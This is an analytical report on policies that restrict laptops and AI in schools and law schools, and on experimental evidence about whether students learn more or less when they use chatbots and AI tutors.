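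Richard Stacey, the associate dean, told students that distraction wasn't the faculty's main concern. He thinks students who type nearly everything they hear can't think about it properly, according to CTV News' *U of T's law school wants to have laptop-free classrooms*. This explains why Toronto allows tablets and Chicago doesn't. Stacey may be right about typing, but the West Point students did about as badly with flat tablets as with laptops. If distraction was the cause, Toronto loses much of the benefit of laptop-free classrooms by allowing tablets, even though it forbids students to use them for anything unrelated to the class.

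TaxProf Blog's *Toronto Law's Laptop-Free Classrooms Have an AI Twist* welcomes the use of AI to replace some of what students lose without laptops. But Toronto's faculty warns that AI-generated notes may contain errors and tells students to check them, which first-year students are least able to do. Chicago's human scribes also make mistakes, but a classmate can ask the scribe what a line means.

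The framework applies to at least 15 courses, seven of them in the first year. In an August survey by the Students' Law Society, 76% of respondents disagreed that the framework would benefit their education. About 240 of the roughly 640 students took part. Students who disliked the framework were probably more likely to answer, and few could have tried it yet.

When instructors choose their own device rules, an upper-year student who badly wants to type can look for another course, but she may have to take notes one way in the morning and another after lunch. Crane prefers a single rule for all core 1L courses, partly because an instructor who bans laptops on her own gets all the complaints in her student evaluations. The University of Georgia School of Law's compromise is to ban devices by default but let any instructor lift the ban.

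### The first term

The University of Chicago Law School's *What Role Should AI Play in Legal Education?* (2026), published early in the autumn quarter, includes comments from ten new students. Maya Vibhakar couldn't remember when she had last written notes by hand, but she had seen AI used "as such a crutch in college" and felt positive about the ban, and Vyomika Gandhi was excited about it. The school chose these students, and most of them were describing what they hoped would happen.

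Grant Booker, another of the ten, wants AI to help turn his notes into outlines, the course summaries that law students make before exams. Deciding what belongs in an outline is one of the main ways to learn a course, so AI could easily take over the work that students learn from. That risk seems smaller with the use Hubbard approves of, having AI write quiz questions from class notes. The device ban may make it a little slower to outline with AI, because Booker's notes from core classes will be on paper.

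Chicago has promised to review the policy but has not yet published results from the pilot. Average grades won't show much, because the school's strict curve keeps them about the same however much students learn. Every 1L section follows the same rule, so there is no comparison group. A better test would be to reuse an exam question from an earlier year and have professors mark both sets of answers without knowing which year each came from.

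## Whether working without AI improves learning

The rules at Chicago, Berkeley and Boston University, like the moratoriums in New York City and Los Angeles, are based on the assumption that students who hand work to AI learn less. Unlike the laptop studies, more recent experiments can test this. In these experiments, students tend to learn less when AI does the work for them, while those who use it to explain the material often learn as much as others or more. Very few of the experiments involve young children.

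### Doing well with AI and learning from it

Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for handing a mental task to a tool. It is often sensible. An engineer who does long division on a calculator, for example, loses no skill she needs. Offloading becomes a problem when the tool does the step the student needs to practise, as when a teenager learning to factor quadratic equations has a chatbot factor them.

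Finished homework looks the same whether or not a student used AI, so to measure learning, researchers have to test students alone and without it, preferably after enough time for them to forget what they only half understood. They also need a comparison group that studied the same material without AI, since almost anyone who practises improves.

A gap between a student's homework and exam marks is much weaker evidence. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored far higher on assignments where they could use AI than on supervised exams, but warns that the two also differ in format, stakes and timing. The same caution applies to the Brown University course where the average fell by half.

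### A plain chatbot in high school mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. The students practised math in four 90-minute sessions over a semester and took exams on the material without help. The sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

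One group practised with traditional resources such as the textbook, according to Knowledge at Wharton. A second group could also ask GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but followed teachers' guidance and gave hints instead of answers.

| Group | Practice, compared with the textbook group | Exam without AI, compared with the textbook group |
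|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | Little or no loss |

These percentages are relative to the textbook group's marks. If that group had averaged 60 out of 100 on the exam, a 17% drop would mean an average of about 50.

Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said students tend to use ordinary chatbots as "an answer machine", according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Students copied GPT Base's answers even when they were wrong. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school math, so this part of the harm has probably shrunk, but students who copy correct answers still don't practise solving the problems.

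GPT Tutor mostly prevented the harm, but students who used it didn't do clearly better on the exam, even though their practice marks had more than doubled. A school that looked only at practice marks would have judged both tools a great success.

### Whether a tutor should withhold answers

AI did much better in a Harvard physics course. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (2024; final version in *Scientific Reports*, 2025), Kestin, Miller and colleagues compared an AI tutor with an active learning class, in which students work on problems together and the instructor gives feedback. The 194 students each covered one topic with the tutor and another in class, in consecutive weeks. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time.

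The researchers had put a lot of work into this tutor. They told it to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer, and Kestin gave it the feedback notes he planned to use in class, according to KQED. He has cautioned against using the result to justify replacing teachers. Neither group worked unaided, so the experiment is better evidence of how good a tutor AI can be than of the value of working without one. It also covered only two lessons.

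Together, these two experiments suggest that a chatbot should make students try first. Newer trials are less clear about this. Stanford University's AI Hub for Education keeps a review of research on AI in schools, and in the November 2026 update Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe several of them:

- Among 199 US college students, those who got the correct answer and an explanation immediately scored higher on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints.
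- In a data science course with 97 graduate students, making students write their own debugging hints before they saw AI's had no significant effect on a later test.
- Among 105 university students in Spain, those whose access to a chatbot depended on a program that timed it scored higher than those with unlimited access, but not significantly higher than those with no chatbot.

Walker and colleagues suggest that the content of the help may matter more than whether the tool withholds the answer. Teachers supplied the guidance for GPT Tutor, while AI wrote the hints in the trial where students given immediate answers did better. A hint may waste time if it doesn't address what the student misunderstood.

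### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested adults learning a skill for work. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a collection of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half the engineers were allowed to use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

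In a study published by the AI company Anthropic, programmers who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz, while those who worked without it averaged 67%. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The largest gap in scores was on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had made more errors during the task and had to fix them, which probably taught them how.

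The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
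| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then let it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Kept asking it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

People who asked the assistant about concepts did about as well as those with no AI. But these groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the ones who asked good questions might have done well anyway. The 17-point gap between the two main groups is much better evidence because the researchers assigned people at random. However, they gave the quiz just after the task, so they can't say how much anyone remembered a month later.

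### Equal study time

Contractor and Reyes (2026), two economists at Middlebury College in Vermont, found the opposite with undergraduates. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, they gave 211 students 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. They randomly chose which rooms could use AI, and proctors enforced a ban in the others. All the students then took a short test without AI. About a week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay, again without AI.

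On the first test, students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. That is 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. A week later the gap was 3.9 points, and the AI group's unaided essays were 0.24 standard deviations better. Both later differences fall slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

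The first result also needs correcting because students with AI access were more likely to break the rules on the first test, which allowed no outside help. The increase was 9.6 percentage points by the students' own reports and smaller by proctors' observations. Excluding the students who admitted breaking the rules reduces the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody appears to have cheated on the second test, a week later, so its result is more trustworthy.

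Most of the AI users asked ChatGPT to explain things, and they still had an advantage in the second session. The 9% or so who had it do the work for them wrote first essays that were 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but their unaided essays a week later were no better. This fits the Turkish result well, although that group was probably only six or seven students.

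In the Middlebury experiment, both groups had the same amount of time and almost everyone used all of it, but students doing homework can stop whenever they like. In a Brazilian trial that Walker and colleagues describe, 85 business students prepared a presentation with either ChatGPT or traditional resources. The ChatGPT group spent 3.2 hours on it, while the others spent 5.8, and did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. They may have learned less because they studied for little more than half as long, but if AI let them stop early, that is still a drawback of using it.

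Contractor and Reyes cite a similar pattern among Chinese secondary students who used AI. Those who finished their homework fastest accounted for most of the loss in exam scores, while those who spent as long on it as classmates without AI scored about as well as those classmates.

The largest study of real schoolwork also points this way. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million interactions on ALEKS, an online math platform, by US students from fifth grade to college. Word problems are easier to enter into a chatbot than problems about graphs. After ChatGPT came out, older students began to spend less time on word problems than on graph problems when unsupervised. On supervised questions, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. For a student who previously had a 70% chance of getting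 a word problem right, that would mean a drop to about 64%.

The researchers didn't assign anyone to use AI, so something else could have changed how students handled text problems. But any other cause would have to explain why students spent less time on them only when unsupervised, and why their marks then fell when they were supervised. The simplest explanation is that students had AI do their homework.

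These results are consistent if AI helps students learn more per minute but also tempts them to study for less time. In that case, AI is safer to use in class than at home, because a teacher can keep students working. The moratoriums remove AI from classrooms but can't stop students from using it at home. New York's high school pilots use short, supervised sessions, which are closer to the conditions in which AI has helped.

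### Law students after the AI is gone

Only one randomised trial in this report tests law students without AI after they have used it, and its result is some evidence against the approach at Berkeley and Chicago. Four professors at the University of Minnesota gave about 100 second- and third-year students a series of legal tasks, according to Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*. The students first wrote a memo drawing together the law from a packet of materials, and those who used AI finished sooner and wrote memos that were 50% to 70% better. Everyone then applied the law to a client's problem without AI, and the students who had used it earlier still did better.

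Daniel Schwarcz, one of the professors, thinks AI gave the students a stronger understanding of the governing law, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. He said that using it well "can also make you a better lawyer". The experiment doesn't fully support that claim, because the second memo used the same materials as the first. It shows that students could build on an analysis they had just done with AI. A new packet on a different area of law would have been a better test of skill.

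The students in the trial had also completed at least a year of law school. Unlike first-year students, they could already read a case and had some idea of what a good memo looks like. The trial is therefore a better argument against Berkeley's default for third-year students than against Chicago's closed first-year exams.

In the last task, everyone used AI to revise the second memo. Weak drafts often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse. That is a risk for Columbia students, who may ask AI for clearer phrasing in their papers. They may do better not to use it on paragraphs that are already good.

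*AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a newer randomised trial in which 131 students prepared for bar exam questions. All three groups studied with AI, so the trial can compare ways of using AI but cannot show whether students would have learned more without it.

### Mamdani's claim about younger children

Mayor Mamdani said when he announced New York's moratorium that he had "yet to see a study showing that AI is beneficial" for elementary and middle school students, except for research paid for by companies that stand to profit (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026).

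That fairly described what Stanford had collected at the time. Its previous review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), covered 20 studies strong enough to support causal claims, and none of them tested AI used by students in US schools. The November update has 52 such studies, 42 of them on AI that students use. Five of the new studies took place in US schools. None of the student studies that list an age or grade covers children younger than fifth grade.

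The table shows the main results for middle school and for the elementary reading trials covered in *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), from the National Student Support Accelerator, a separate Stanford centre.

| What researchers tested | Students | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI tutor added to a math practice platform | 6,997 in US grades 6–8 | No overall gain on a delayed test | Oreopoulos and colleagues, for the National Bureau of Economic Research |
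| Google's Gemini in half of math lessons for eight weeks | 1,423 in grades 7–8 in Sierra Leone | Scores 0.258 standard deviations higher | Google and Fab AI |
| Coursemojo, an AI reading and writing program | 2,045 sixth graders in Tennessee | About 8 points higher on the state English test | LXD Research |
| Coursemojo | 2,771 sixth graders in Texas | 10.5 points higher on the state test, no difference on another | LXD Research |
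| An AI reading platform, with or without human support | Elementary students in two US districts | No gain in reading | Stanford researchers |

The first trial is the largest and supports Mamdani. The tutor slowed students down, so they completed fewer questions. It helped only when students had to get three questions in a row right before moving on, and then only on one item they had practised. These results give a school little reason to buy the tutor. But the researchers found no overall loss in learning, so the trial isn't evidence that the tutor harms children.

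Mamdani sets aside results like the one from Sierra Leone. It comes from a randomised trial, and the effect is large for an eight-week trial, so dismissing it because Google was involved seems hasty. But it probably doesn't transfer well to New York. Students worked in pairs on goals their teachers had set and then discussed the work as a class, so the trial tested a different way of teaching as well as a chatbot.

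The Coursemojo studies are harder to classify because the review doesn't record who paid for them. They compared students who used the program with students who didn't, without random assignment, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Someone who considers the studies independent could cite them against Mamdani, but they aren't strong enough to settle the matter.

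The elementary trials mostly measured whether children would use the platform. When researchers left them to work independently, 40% to 47% never used it. Those who logged on averaged two to five minutes a week and stopped after four or five weeks. Check-ins from a human tutor increased use, but reading didn't improve. The researchers concluded that getting students to use a tool may matter as much as its quality, according to K-12 Dive.

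One parent described a similar problem to LA School Report. Her son refused even to try Amira, the reading tutor whose AI New York has switched off, and her daughter lost interest after it focused on the wrong mistakes. Children who won't use a program can't benefit from it, but they also aren't relying on it to think for them.

Mamdani's claim is too broad in one respect. Walker and colleagues include a trial of Tutor CoPilot, which suggests to human tutors what to say next during a math session. According to the National Student Support Accelerator, students whose tutors had it were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was nine points for students of lower-rated tutors. The trial included 1,800 students across school grades. Susanna Loeb, who helped run it, also co-wrote the Stanford review. The moratorium doesn't cover AI that only adults use, so New York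 could adopt such a tool without changing its policy.

There is also a possible counterexample from primary school. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* cites a study in which primary students got better at word problems with a ChatGPT-based system that adjusted its help to each child. The paper calls this result promising but warns against generalising from one study.

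New York's moratorium still lets teachers use AI to produce materials, which may deserve more scrutiny. In a Turkish trial with 193 teachers and 2,816 students in grades 5 to 12, giving teachers an AI assistant for a semester reduced students' motivation and confidence. Average exam scores didn't change, but scores fell among students of weaker teachers. The teachers mostly used the assistant to produce materials, which they barely revised.

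### What the experiments leave out

Most of the trials lasted a single session or a few weeks. The Brazilian test, given after 45 days, is one of the longest follow-ups. Walker and colleagues say the evidence doesn't yet show whether AI can produce lasting gains. These short trials can't show lasting harm either. Nobody has followed sixth graders who wrote without AI for a year to see how well they write in ninth grade, which is roughly what New York would need to know.

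The Turkish students used GPT-4 and the Middlebury students used GPT-4o, both far behind the systems available by late 2026. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* combined earlier studies and found no significant difference between model versions, but it compared only ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. Newer models should explain things better and make fewer mistakes, but they can also finish a whole assignment with almost no effort from the student, so it is hard to guess whether they are better or worse for learning than the older ones.

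Researchers also tend to test knowledge they can measure quickly, and most of these experiments used short quizzes, math problems or brief essays. None tested whether students who use AI get worse at planning a 20-page paper, the ability that Boston University's English Department and Chicago's law school most want to protect.

Almost nobody has tested an integrity rule. The Middlebury experiment comes closest because half of its rooms had an AI ban, but two proctors watched each room for a little over half an hour. Berkeley can't supervise students that way while they write a seminar paper. At home, some students will ignore a ban, others will obey it and work harder, and a few will obey it and get stuck. The rule's effect depends on how many students respond in each way, and an experiment with perfect enforcement can't measure that.

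New York could use its high school pilots to study whether working without AI improves learning. If more classes apply than the pilots can take, the city could choose among them by lottery and later give every class that applied the same test without AI. The results would be better evidence than teachers' opinions of the programs.

### The case for restriction

The best argument for limits is that students left alone with a chatbot often use it in ways that harm their learning. The Turkish students did, and the ALEKS data suggest that many others have. Students may also not notice the harm. Those who used GPT Base misjudged how much they had learned. At Middlebury, students who had worked without AI thought using it would have raised their later test scores by 25.5 percentage points, but the real effect was 3.9.

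Using AI may also make people less persistent. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* summarises three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which people did better at math and reading with AI but gave up sooner and did worse once they had to work alone. If children get used to immediate help, an occasional in-class essay might not be enough to teach them to keep trying.

The National Student Support Accelerator's *Research on AI Tutoring* warns that schools are buying AI tutors faster than researchers can find out which ones work. So far there is little evidence that elementary students would be much worse off if their district waited a year to buy them.

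### The case for guided use

Supporters of guided use can cite Contractor and Reyes, who combined 14 other experimental studies and found that AI raised test scores by an average of 0.19 standard deviations. Those studies varied widely, and many tested specially built tutors, so this isn't an estimate of what happens when a school simply allows ChatGPT. But a total ban would prevent the gains as well as the harm.

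A ban would also do the most harm to students who have nobody else to ask. Without AI, a child who has no parent or private tutor to explain a fraction in the evening might leave the problem blank. Burns (2026) argues in *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* that AI tutoring can have many benefits if designers build in safeguards, and favours combining it with human teaching.

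Getting students to use AI well is difficult. Researchers have tried written guidance, which is inexpensive and resembles the AI literacy modules that New York and several colleges now require. In one experiment that Contractor and Reyes cite, guidance raised later test scores by 0.22 standard deviations. In another, students who received guidance pasted fewer questions into the chatbot but did no better on the exam. Requiring students to take notes while they used a chatbot helped a little, by 0.13 to 0.14 standard deviations.

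For college students, the evidence against having AI write an assignment is much stronger than the evidence against asking it to explain one. Columbia's policy follows this distinction fairly closely. Berkeley also allows self-tutoring, though its ban on uploading course materials makes this harder. There is hardly any evidence either way for second graders.
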